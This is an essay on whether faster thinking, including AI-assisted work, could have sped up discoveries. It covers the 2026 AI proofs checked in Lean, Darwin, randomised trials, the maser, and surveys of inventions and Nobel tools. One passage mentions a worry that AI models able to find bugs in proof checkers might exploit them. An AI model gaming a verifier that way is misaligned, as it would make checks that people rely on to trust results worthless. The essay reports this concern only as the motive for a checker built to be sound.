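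Running times are public for only some of these results, including the proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture concerns formulas of low degree whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. They proposed that if the value of such a formula varies noticeably over random inputs, at least one input must make a noticeable difference by itself. It follows that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random data with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence on an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day. According to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), human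 experts have since gone through the proof and understood it.

The famous P versus NP question, which dates from 1971, was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, where "easy" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The new algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't answer it, because the algorithm's running time grows much faster than that. Companies publish their successes more readily than their failures, so the success rate of these systems is hard to judge.

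### The Riemann hypothesis

The oldest of the problems solved in 2026 concerns prime numbers, which thin out gradually among larger numbers. Mathematicians have a smooth estimate of how many there are up to any number *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in that estimate with the *zeta function*, and in particular with its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero. Apart from one well-understood set, he thought, all the zeros lie on a single line. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from before the proof, quotes his remark that this was "very probably" true. If it is, then for every *x* above about 2,700 the estimate is wrong by less than

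√x ln x / (8π).

For *x* equal to a trillion, this limits the error to 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes.

By 2021 computers had checked more than twelve trillion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function and found them all on the critical line. Such evidence would satisfy people in most sciences, but in mathematics it can mislead. The logarithmic integral, a smooth estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, is too high at every large *x* for which anyone has counted the primes, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many *x*. The first such *x* is probably near 10^316.

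On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The first pieces of the argument date from early October, so the main work took about six weeks, after months of earlier collaboration. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. An earlier attempt supports that. In August a colleague of Alpöge's who is not a mathematician asked Claude to try the hypothesis, and it went through 650 ideas without success. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 subordinate agents for a day and a half. Anthropic reports that this produced a new bound concerning the zeros, but not a proof.

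The proof surprised even well-informed people. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that a proof might come in 2050, with AI's help. Professional forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium prize problems, which include Riemann's, by the end of the year.

The thinking gap is 167 years, but much of that time went into building mathematics that the proof uses. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. A brilliant contemporary of Riemann's would have needed no equipment, but would have had to invent all that mathematics first, which might have taken one person several lifetimes at an ordinary speed.

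### Checking a proof and checking a claim about nature

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which people or machines write out each step of an argument so precisely that a program can check it. He released no paper. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013.

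*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. A program can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, so people also compared Alpöge's theorem with a definition of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that all these checks were complete the day after the release.

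A checking program can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and people worried that an AI might exploit one. He responded by writing the faster of the two programs above. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

Checking proofs used to be much slower. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of Kepler's claim that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. A panel of referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then wrote a version that computers could check, finishing in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists it and the four-colour theorem among the theorems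 that computers have now verified in full.

Understanding a proof still takes time. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline of his argument read as if "written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Impagliazzo called the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable. According to 许, a working group plans to write a proof that people can follow throughout and to meet about it in 2027. In these cases people already have the result but need more thinking to explain it.

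Quick checking also means that mistakes waste less time and effort. Claude's 650 failed ideas used some computing time, whereas 650 wrong theories of a new particle might each have needed a search at a collider. But a proof checker can't establish which theory of nature is right. It could have confirmed that Einstein's and Nordström's predictions about starlight each follow from their equations, and physicists would still have needed the eclipse of 1919 to learn which prediction was right. Lobachevsky likewise needed measurements to test whether real space departs from Euclid's rules. He turned to the parallaxes of stars, but the measurements of his day were far too crude to show a departure.

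In 2026 OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases. Hales calls the result a "forced blowup", meaning that a smoothly pushed fluid in the equations can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI put the whole result into Lean, so the theorem is secure. But it does not settle the physical question of when the equations stop describing water. They must do so before the speed becomes infinite, because water consists of molecules and no molecule moves infinitely fast. Finding out where would take a laboratory or a trustworthy model of the molecules.

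Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind these proofs does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The Riemann proof does not rule that out, since mathematical questions are clear and a machine can reliably check whether it has answered them. Some problems in the natural sciences come close to this. Anyone with a new theory of gravity after 1882 could test it in an afternoon against the known drift of Mercury's orbit. Fast reasoning is most likely to repeat its success where the decisive measurements already exist, as they did for Mercury. It could have helped much less with the Higgs boson, because nobody could calculate the particle's mass from the theory.

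## Ideas and inventions that could have come earlier

Natural selection takes a page to explain and needs no equations, yet few biologists had heard of it before 1859. In *Accidents of life* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins finds this puzzling because Newton did work that looks harder almost two centuries earlier, and he asks why the idea eluded Aristotle. The randomised trial in medicine and a fair number of inventions also came late. People had most of the ingredients for decades or centuries before anyone combined them.

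### Natural selection

Charles Darwin's argument starts from things any farmer knows. Offspring differ from one another, they tend to resemble their parents, and many die before they can breed. Those whose differences help them survive have more offspring, so the helpful features spread. Breeders do the same thing deliberately when they breed only their woolliest sheep.

The least obvious part of natural selection is how severe the competition must be. If every pair of birds raised four young that all went on to breed, their numbers would double each generation and grow a billionfold in thirty. Darwin took this point from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that human populations tend to outgrow their food. *Following Darwin's footsteps* quotes his recollection of reading Malthus "for amusement" in October 1838 and seeing at once what the argument implied. Alfred Russel Wallace, who collected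 specimens for a living, had also read Malthus. He remembered the argument in February 1858, while recovering from a fever in what is now Indonesia, and worked out the same theory in a few hours.

Darwin's voyage on the *Beagle* did more to raise the question of how species change than to answer it. In *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography*, he lists what made him suspect that they change. He had dug up fossils in South America of huge armoured animals resembling the armadillos that still live there. As he travelled south, he saw closely related species replace one another. The animals of the Galápagos looked South American but differed slightly from island to island. He could not explain how living things come to fit their habits so well until he read Malthus.

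He also needed an old earth. Suppose a variety breeds true and leaves a fraction *s* more offspring than its rivals. The ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, so multiplying that ratio by *R* takes

ln R / ln(1 + s)

generations. To go from one in a thousand to all but one in a thousand, *R* must be about a million, and with *s* at 1 per cent this takes nearly 1,400 generations. Someone who dated the Creation to 4004 BC had room for about four such changes in an animal with a one-year generation, and for none in a horse. By 1800 the Scottish geologist James Hutton had argued that the earth is immensely old, and Georges Cuvier had shown that mammoths were an extinct species.

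Hutton also thought of natural selection. Why Evolution Is True's *Patrick Matthew* (2022) dates Hutton's version to 1794, four years before Malthus's essay, so the idea did not strictly require Malthus. According to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Hutton used selection to explain varieties but thought that God had ordained the species. In 1813 the physician William Wells applied the principle only to human races, as Darwin noted in a historical sketch reproduced at Darwin Online. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish horticulturalist, went further in 1831. Darwin conceded that Matthew had given "precisely the same view" of the origin of species as his own, but it was scattered through an appendix to a book on timber for the navy, and nobody noticed it until Matthew pointed it out himself.

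In 1908 Wallace tried to explain why he and Darwin had discovered natural selection when greater intellects had failed. His main explanation, in *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal* (1909), was that both had collected beetles when young. Britain alone has more than 3,000 beetle species, many of which differ only in small details. Both men then travelled in regions rich in species, where they had plenty of time alone to think. Wallace thought that Thomas Huxley and Herbert Spencer lacked the collector's turn of mind, and that Wells and Matthew knew too little about species to see what the principle could explain. This is plausible, but it rests on two people, and many other beetle collectors in Victorian England never had the idea. If Wallace was right, the discovery required an unusual combination of experiences, and a faster thinker would still have needed years of travel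 to acquire it.

The knowledge needed to explain species by natural selection was probably available by about 1800, some 38 years before Darwin had the idea. The bare mechanism required only what farmers knew about their animals, so someone could have thought of it in Aristotle's time or earlier.

The historian Peter Bowler doubts that the theory of natural selection was "in the air" even in the 1850s. *What If Darwin Had Never Existed?* (2013), an extract from his book *Darwin Deleted* published by Popular Science, imagines Darwin falling overboard in 1832. Bowler suspects that most biologists would then not have encountered the theory until the early twentieth century. The reception of its first announcement supports him. Darwin's friends had his and Wallace's papers read to the Linnean Society in London in July 1858, and Dawkins writes that everyone ignored them.

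Biologists paid attention in 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* with twenty years of evidence behind it. Wallace put his own share of the work at one week. Faster thinking would have shortened Darwin's reading and writing, but it would not have sped up his experiments, in which he bred pigeons and soaked seeds in salt water to see whether they could survive an ocean crossing. Measurements of selection in the wild came later. After a storm in Rhode Island in 1898, Hermon Bumpus collected 136 stunned sparrows, of which 64 died, and found that the survivors had different proportions from the dead. His test came 60 years after Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838, although it required little more than a storm and some measuring instruments.

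### The randomised trial

A doctor who gives a new drug to the patients most likely to benefit cannot tell whether the drug helped or they would have recovered anyway. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign the treatment by chance, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. Historians usually cite the British Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, as the first modern example. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill assigned patients by random numbers and kept the assignments in sealed envelopes, so that the doctors admitting patients could not predict who would get the drug. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest.

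If the drug made no difference, each of those 18 deaths was about equally likely to fall in either group, as in a coin toss. The chance that four or fewer would fall in the drug group is then

(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸,

or about 1 in 65. The numbers on top count the ways of choosing none, one, two, three or four deaths out of 18. Blaise Pascal could have done this sum in 1654.

Jan Baptist van Helmont, a Flemish physician who opposed bloodletting, proposed a randomized trial in a book published in 1648, three centuries before the streptomycin trial of 1948. He challenged bloodletting's defenders to take several hundred people with fevers, divide them by casting lots, and see how many funerals each side had.

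The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks randomised controlled trials could have been invented much earlier. Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010) quotes him as saying that they are "way behind their time", and that Aristotle or one of his students could have thought of them. The Greeks knew how to draw lots, but Aristotle's student would also have had to see the value of both deliberate experiment and randomising. The economists Levitt and List, in a history of field experiments, note that people are thought to have first realised the power of experiment in the Renaissance.

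After van Helmont proposed a randomised trial of bloodletting, the main obstacle was that doctors had little reason to want one. They earned money from bloodletting and trusted their own judgement. Before antibiotics, few treatments were effective enough for a trial of a hundred patients to show it. The statistician Ronald Fisher made the theoretical case for randomising in the 1920s, using farm plots, where nobody objected to assigning fertiliser at random. Faster thinking could have produced the design centuries sooner, but each trial would still have taken as long as the patients took to recover or die.

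### The maser

The maser, the laser's forerunner, generates very pure microwaves. Charles Townes and his group at Columbia University got the first one working in 1954. Masers depend on *stimulated emission*, which Einstein described in 1917. When a wave of the right frequency meets a molecule in a high-energy state, the molecule can drop to a lower state and add its energy to the wave. But a molecule already in the lower state absorbs energy from the wave, so the wave grows only if more molecules are in the upper state than in the lower.

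In matter at a steady temperature *T*, this never happens. The ratio of upper to lower is

e^(−hν/kT),

where *h* is Planck's constant, ν the frequency and *k* a constant that converts temperature to energy. For ammonia at room temperature and a frequency of 24 billion cycles per second, the ratio is 0.996, so the wave loses slightly more than it gains. Most physicists therefore saw no use for stimulated emission as an amplifier. Radio engineers had known since about 1913 that feeding part of an amplifier's output back into its input makes it generate a steady wave of its own, but few of them knew any quantum theory.

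Townes knew both subjects, having studied molecules as a physicist and spent the war designing radar systems at Bell Laboratories. In 1951 he realised that an electric field could remove the low-energy molecules from a beam of ammonia and send the rest into a metal cavity, where the microwaves they emitted would bounce back and forth and keep growing. Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, two eminent colleagues, told him that it would not work and that he was wasting money.

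The thinking gap from Einstein to Townes is 34 years. It shrinks to six if the enabling date is 1945, because Townes relied on microwave equipment that engineers had developed for wartime radar. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow, and Joseph Weber in Maryland, had similar ideas at about the same time, which suggests that the equipment mattered. But the laser, which does with light what Townes's maser did with microwaves, did not need radar. The first gas laser, in 1960, was a tube of helium and neon with an electric discharge and a mirror at each end. Physicists of the 1930s had all of these, though perhaps not mirrors that reflected enough of the light. To the extent that the separation between physics and radio engineering caused the delay, physicists would have gained more from knowing some radio engineering than from thinking faster.

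### Late inventions and the demand for them

Tabarrok calls ideas that could have come earlier "ideas behind their time". One of his examples is experimental economics, which, according to Isegoria, he thinks Adam Smith or David Ricardo could have invented. He returned to the subject in 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, where he grants that some supposed examples depended on something that wasn't available until later. PCR is one of these if it could not have been invented before machine-made primers.

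The bicycle is another invention that seemed to come late. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of progress, traces human-powered vehicles back to a design by the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana in the early 1400s. For the next four centuries, inventors tried to build four-wheeled mechanical carriages, which were probably too heavy to be practical. In 1817 Karl von Drais built something more like a mechanical horse, with two wheels in line, and pushed it along with his feet. He made it from wood and iron, so the delay seemed to come from a lack of imagination. But a reader told Crawford that Drais had reportedly also used brass ball bearings, a much newer technology. A bicycle that many people wanted to ride also needed chains and inflatable tyres, which came in the 1880s. By 2022 Crawford no longer found the delay surprising.

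The late arrival of John Kay's flying shuttle, invented in 1733, is harder to explain. Weavers had passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for some five thousand years, and wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Kay sped up the work by adding some wood and string. A list of late inventions at The Roots of Progress, Crawford's blog, cites the historian Anton Howes, who found no technical, economic, legal or social barrier to an earlier shuttle. Howes thinks people often don't innovate because it never occurs to them. Kay's own experience was discouraging, since competitors pirated his patent and angry weavers drove him to France.

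A lack of customers also delays many inventions, even when the necessary tools and ideas exist. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, cites Korean printing with movable type, which came before Gutenberg's but had no market. Once an invention is both possible and wanted, he expects the delay to depend on how many people are working on such problems, how quickly they hear of one another's results, how large the market is and whether society disapproves. He therefore considers a delay of some years normal for recent inventions, several decades normal for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries normal before that.

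A commenter at The Roots of Progress objected that social and cultural restrictions could explain any delay, which makes the model hard to prove wrong. The criticism is fair, since Crawford could not immediately think of a gap that the model fails to explain. His argument about demand is stronger, because faster-thinking inventors in 1600 would not have given England a middle class with money to spend on bicycles.

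### Potter's survey of 190 inventions

People who collect examples of inventions that could have come earlier look for surprising ones, so their lists can't show how common long delays are. In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, used a broader list of 190 inventions. He asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 how early a skilled team could have made each one, given five years and no new science. For 166 of them, Claude gave the earliest date at which success was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward.

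The plausible date was within 50 years of the actual one for 64 per cent of the inventions, and the straightforward date was within 50 years for 90 per cent. Of the 60 listed inventions made after 1900, three-quarters came within ten years of the straightforward date. Missing technology held inventions back more often than missing science. Tabarrok cites the aeroplane, which needed an engine powerful for its weight. Such engines existed by about 1880, so the earliest feasible date is the late 1880s, some fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The Wrights spent several of those years testing gliders and wing shapes, and faster thinking could have shortened that work only partly.

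Tabarrok finds the results reassuring because most useful technologies seem to arrive soon after they become possible. That is true by the straightforward dates, but by the plausible dates, more than a third of the inventions could have come over 50 years sooner. The plausible dates are better for estimating the most time that faster thinking could have saved.

He names the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as the most overdue inventions, followed by the Jacquard loom and canning. A lack of equipment explains little of the delay for at least three of these. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a roll of paper. Chemists had been making ether since the sixteenth century, and Humphry Davy suggested nitrous oxide for surgery in 1800, but surgeons took up anaesthesia only after 1846. Nicolas Appert published his method of preserving food in sealed, heated bottles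 in 1810, more than forty years after Spallanzani had kept broth from spoiling in much the same way.

Potter published the full prompt and Claude's answer for each invention, so anyone can check the reasoning. But all the judgements came from a single model, trained on text that described how every invention turned out. A solution looks easier in hindsight, which would make the estimated dates too early. The training text also included histories that tend to explain an invention by whatever came just before it, which would make the dates too late. It is unclear which error is larger.

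Potter's rule also requires only that a device work, not that anyone would use it. In a post at The Roots of Progress on how to judge such cases, Crawford argues that an impractical device is only a prototype. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven spinning ball in the first century, but by one estimate Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque. So useful versions of some inventions may have become possible well after Claude's date.

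Delays after 1900 are short partly because an invention cannot be delayed for longer than its newest component has existed. A device that contains a transistor cannot be a century late, because the transistor dates from 1947, but one made of wood and string can be thousands of years late. Delays can also add up along a chain of inventions. If each of five inventions depends on the one before and comes ten years late, the last arrives fifty years late, but a survey that takes the earlier dates as given would show a delay of only ten years.

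Potter left out pure discoveries, so his figures do not cover natural selection or relativity. Delays for such discoveries may well be longer, since they lack the buyers that an inventor can expect for a better loom.

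## Counts across hundreds of discoveries

Potter left discoveries out of his survey, but several researchers have tried to classify them. They usually start from the Nobel prizes, because a committee has already selected the discoveries. The largest counts are by Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council. He concludes that new methods and tools drive science as a whole, but some of his most striking results depend on what he counts as a tool.

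### Krauss's 761 discoveries

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, combined all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel prize in science between 1901 and 2022 with 228 others from seven general books that list a hundred great scientists and their discoveries. For each discovery, he looked at the publication that announced it and recorded whether the authors had made observations, run an experiment or tested a hypothesis. He also recorded whether they had used a "sophisticated" method or instrument, by which he means one that extends people's senses or powers of thought.

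Researchers made observations in 94 per cent of the discoveries, tested a hypothesis in 81 per cent and ran an experiment in 75 per cent. They did all three in 71 per cent. They used a sophisticated method or instrument in every discovery. The 6 per cent made without observations, about 46 discoveries, include Roger Penrose's 1965 proof that general relativity leads to black holes and John Nash's equilibrium, a situation in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

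Krauss was arguing against the textbook claim that all scientists follow one method of observing, hypothesising and experimenting, and his figures are good evidence against it. They are much weaker evidence that discoveries depend on instruments. He counts mathematics as a sophisticated method, so his figure of 100 per cent does not show how many discoveries needed apparatus. Penrose needed only pencil and paper, but he counts as having used a tool, just as Galileo does. Almost any theoretical physicist would count too, since nobody can do the subject without mathematics.

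Statistics causes the same difficulty. Krauss finds statistical methods in 62 per cent of the discoveries, while centrifuges, X-ray diffraction and spectrometers each appear in at least 10 per cent. By the definitions used here, a statistical method is an idea, because someone can work it out by reasoning. Many of the 62 per cent must also have needed an instrument, since scientists mostly use statistics to analyse measurements, but the published totals do not separate those discoveries from the rest. The totals show only that observations with a physical instrument contributed to at most 94 per cent of the discoveries. A discovery that used a statistical method also did not necessarily have to wait for that method to be invented. Averaging ten readings counts as using statistics, for example, and people have averaged readings for centuries.

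He uses the same broad definition in his other studies. In *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods* (2024), he lists the game theory of 1950, along with randomised trials, as a new method that opened up parts of economics. In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025), he traces more than 350 fields to a new method or tool. About a quarter of those fields are the study of a method, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography. For these the finding is true by definition, since nobody could have studied laser physics without the idea of a laser. He also concludes that how fast new fields appear depends mainly on how fast new tools are made. To show that, he would also need to count the new tools that opened no field.

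### How soon discoveries follow their tools

In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), a book that brings together his studies, Krauss gives the average time between a new tool and the discovery it led to as 30 years in the 1800s, 21 in the first half of the 1900s, 10 in the second half and 6 most recently. According to AcademicJobs' account of one of his papers, 51 per cent of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of their tool. Because the averages are higher than four years, a minority of recent discoveries must have taken much longer.

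If Krauss has correctly identified the last tool that each discovery needed, these lags are the time scientists took to work out the discovery once they had the tools. The recent average is six years, so on that assumption faster thinking could now save little time.

The measured lag, however, depends heavily on the choice of tool. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool was recent and nobody had applied it to that problem before. Because this rule requires a recent tool, it tends to produce short lags. When Penzias and Wilson found the microwave background in 1965, their antenna was about five years old. They amplified its signal with a maser, a device dating from 1954, and radio astronomy had begun in the early 1930s. The lag is about five years if the tool is the antenna, eleven if it is the maser, and more than thirty if it is radio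 astronomy.

Lags could also have shrunk even if the tools didn't cause the discoveries. If tools appear at random at an average rate of *r* per year, a date picked at random falls on average 1/*r* years after the most recent tool. Scientists now invent tools far more often than they did in the nineteenth century. If a field once got a useful tool every 30 years and now gets one every six, the average lag would fall from 30 years to six even if its discoveries had nothing to do with the tools. Comparing the real lags with those for randomly chosen dates would test this explanation.

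The early averages also rest on fewer cases. Krauss counts 633 discoveries from the period that the Nobel prizes cover, which leaves only 128 for all of earlier history. If he groups lags by the date of the tool, the recent lags are bound to be short because his list of discoveries stops in 2022. An instrument built in 2005, for example, could have a lag of at most 17 years.

The short recent lags may still be real, since Harwit found similar lags in postwar astronomy. However, his dates drew some of the same objections.

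### Methods and theories among the Nobel prizes

Of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, Krauss classes 149, or 28 per cent, as methods or tools in their own right. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald found a much higher share in *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method* (2012). Among the physics, chemistry and medicine prizes from 1991 to 2011, he counted 63 awards for method and 14 for theory, which puts method at 82 per cent. His total of 77 is more than the 63 prizes given in those fields and years, presumably because he counted the parts of some divided prizes separately.

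The two results differ mainly because Greenwald sorted everything into method or theory, while Krauss also has a category for experimental findings. The 1998 physics prize illustrates the difference. In 1982 Daniel Tsui and Horst Störmer put a thin layer of electrons in a very strong magnetic field at a very low temperature and found an electrical effect that theorists had not expected. Robert Laughlin explained it within a year, and the three shared the prize. Greenwald coded the award as one for a method that stimulated theory. But in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) use the experimenters' 1982 paper as an example of a paper not about methods.

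By the definitions used here, the discovery was tool-driven, with a thinking gap of about a year for Laughlin's explanation. Greenwald's label therefore suits it reasonably well, even though the experimenters won for what they found, not how they found it. His ratio of 4.5 to one is higher than Dyson's twenty to seven and has the advantage that anyone can check the list. But the two categories depend on each other. Greenwald found that existing theories had often been essential for developing the prize-winning methods, which then produced data that led to new theories.

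Prize lists also favour instruments. There is no Nobel prize for mathematics, and geology and evolutionary biology seldom qualify. That leaves out natural selection and plate tectonics, two of the best examples of people rethinking evidence they already had. Committees have usually waited for observations before honouring a theory, so a prize list will contain few recent theories, however good they are. Higgs and Englert won in 2013, the year after experimenters found the Higgs boson, and Penrose shared the 2020 prize with astronomers who had tracked stars around a massive object at the centre of our galaxy. Einstein never won for relativity, but three builders of LIGO won in 2017 for detecting the gravitational waves he had predicted from it.

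The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang instead chose their cases by importance. *Revolutionary Science* (2016) includes a table of scientific revolutions and discusses heliocentrism, the germ theory of disease and plate tectonics, among others. They found no common structure. Some revolutions were conceptual and others technological, and they began with puzzle-solving, luck, inspiration or the combination of separate observations. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it cannot give a reliable ratio. But it suggests that Krauss finds one common cause partly because he defines a method so broadly.

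The philosopher Samuel Schindler asks a narrower question, whether scientists observed a phenomenon first or predicted it first. Following Kuhn, he holds that a discovery involves finding that something exists and understanding what it is, and that either can come first. He has sorted the physics prizes for 1972 to 2024 on this basis. The Higgs boson and gravitational waves were clearly predicted first, while Tsui and Störmer's effect was clearly observed first. The microwave background is harder to place, because Alpher and Herman had predicted it but Penzias and Wilson did not know that. Prizes for instruments, such as Ruska's in 1986 for the electron microscope, fit neither category.

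The physicists who predicted the Higgs boson still had to wait for a machine to detect it, so a discovery that was predicted first is not necessarily idea-driven. Schindler's question of whether the prediction or the observation came first separates delays in testing a prediction from delays in explaining an observation better than a count of methods and theories can.

### What ten leading tools cost

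Krauss also looked at the origins of ten tools that contributed to the most Nobel-winning discoveries. Each tool led to at least four such discoveries. He estimated what each tool cost to develop, in 2025 prices.

| Tool | Year | Inventor | Cost to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction | 1912 | Max von Laue | Under $1,000 |
| Ultracentrifuge | 1924 | Theodor Svedberg | $1,000 to $10,000 |
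| Modern statistics | 1925 | Ronald Fisher | Under $1,000 |
| Particle accelerator | 1929 | Ernest Lawrence | $467 |
| Electrophoresis | 1930 | Arne Tiselius | Under $1,000 |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | Ernst Ruska | About $2,800 |
| Partition chromatography | 1941 | Archer Martin and Richard Synge | Under $1,000 |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1946 | Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell | $7,379 |
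| Maser | 1954 | Charles Townes | $5,944 |
| PCR | 1985 | Kary Mullis | A few hundred dollars at most |

Six of the ten tools cost less than $1,000, and none cost more than $10,000. Their inventors were 34 on average, compared with 39 for the other prizewinners. Professors invented only four of them, and doctoral students invented three. Krauss concludes that a resourceful person without money or reputation can change science by fixing a fault in an existing instrument.

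The costs are mostly for parts and leave out wages. James Gordon, a doctoral student, worked on Townes's maser for about three years, and his labor must have cost far more than the $500 (in 1954 dollars) that Townes spent on it. Krauss lists PCR as the work of one person, though the 1985 paper he cites for it has seven authors.

The estimates also leave out the existing industry that the tools depended on. Laue's experiment needed an X-ray tube, a crystal and a photographic plate, which were easy to get because manufacturers already made the tubes and plates. Ruska built his microscope in a Berlin laboratory that was improving cathode-ray instruments for studying surges in power lines. Purcell's group borrowed a large magnet that a colleague had used for cosmic-ray research, and both Bloch and Purcell had worked on radar for part of the war. Mullis's primers would have taken months to make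 in 1970. Someone with a good idea and a few hundred dollars in 1850 could not have built most of these tools.

Developers then had to improve the first versions before they could make many discoveries with them. Lawrence's group made its $25 accelerator from brass, wire and sealing wax, and it accelerated protons to about 80,000 eV. The Bevatron had to give protons some 70,000 times as much energy to make antiprotons, and it cost millions. Krauss mentions in the notes to the table that Lawrence's scaled-up machines soon cost $46,750 in today's money, and that Svedberg obtained a grant worth about $123,700 to extend his work with the centrifuge.

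Ranking tools by how many prizes they led to also favours cheap ones. Thousands of laboratories can afford a centrifuge, so it has many chances to contribute to a discovery. LIGO can detect gravitational waves, but few such instruments will ever exist. The ten tools are therefore a poor guide to what new tools usually cost.

Still, if a tool's parts were cheap and already on sale, the missing part was probably the idea for it, though Krauss does not stress this. Fisher's statistics, for example, needed little more than a calculator. X-ray tubes, crystals and photographic plates were all available by 1896, so the idea for X-ray diffraction lagged the parts by up to 16 years. During that time physicists were unsure whether X-rays were waves, and nobody had thought of using the regular layers of atoms in a crystal to find out. The gap is shorter for the electron microscope. Hans Busch showed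 in 1926 that a magnetic coil can focus electrons as a lens focuses light, and Ruska and Knoll had a working instrument five years later.

Krauss thinks that most toolmakers were practical people who ran into the limits of their equipment, and that theory had little to do with their inventions. Svedberg built his centrifuge because he was trying to see particles too small for existing microscopes, and his student Tiselius then developed electrophoresis to separate proteins that the centrifuge could not. But the maser depended on Einstein's theory of stimulated emission, and Laue was a theorist whose two assistants did the X-ray diffraction experiment. Krauss quotes Lawrence Bragg's remark that what matters in science is "to discover new ways of thinking" about facts, and answers that Bragg's own prize depended on a new X-ray spectrometer. But in this case the new way of thinking came first,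 since Bragg explained Laue's photographs in 1912, before his father built the spectrometer.

Krauss wants governments and universities to set up laboratories devoted to inventing methods. His models are the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where Charles Wilson developed the cloud chamber and Francis Aston the mass spectrograph, and Bell Laboratories, where physicists invented the transistor. Neither laboratory was founded to make tools. His historical data also contain mistakes, such as crediting Bell with the microchip, which Jack Kilby invented at Texas Instruments. But he is probably right that people could invent and share methods faster. Doctors had a modern randomised trial in 1948, but by his account economists took up the method only in the early 2000s, even though they didn't need a new instrument to use it.

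### The growth of methods papers

Counts of prizes cover only the most celebrated work. Krauss and colleagues therefore examined 3,117,335 ordinary and highly cited papers from 1980 to 2019, in the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture, to estimate what share mainly contributed a new method. They trained a program on 180,454 titles and abstracts from ten pairs of journals, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience* and the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods*. The program learned which words are typical of the methods journals and estimated the probability that each other paper belonged with them. On the training journals, its classification matched the journal's label 93.9 per cent of the time.

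By this measure, the share of methods papers rose from about 20 per cent to 40 per cent over the four decades, with increases in every discipline and at every level of citation. Among the most-cited 1 per cent of papers, the share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year at first and by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. The team attributes this to cheap personal computers, the early internet and large projects such as the Human Genome Project. The journal's editors reviewed and accepted a journal version, *The Rise of Methods-Driven Science* (2026), within a day of its submission in July 2026.

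The general rise is believable, but the sudden jump needs checking. It appears only in Web of Science, because the team's other database has good coverage only from the mid-1990s. Web of Science generally began to include abstracts in 1991, close to the date of the jump, and a title alone gives the program much less information. The team excluded papers without abstracts and says that these, together with papers missing other details, made up under 3 per cent of the total. Excluding them would remove the problem if abstracts from the 1980s are as complete as that figure implies.

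It is also uncertain what the program recognises. The team had a large language model sort the same papers, and it matched the journals' labels only 57.6 per cent of the time without examples and 63.7 per cent with twenty. The team concluded that the language model was worse at the task, but papers in methods journals may not match what most readers would call a new method. For example, one of the ten methods journals, a supplement to the *Astrophysical Journal*, publishes many catalogues of data.

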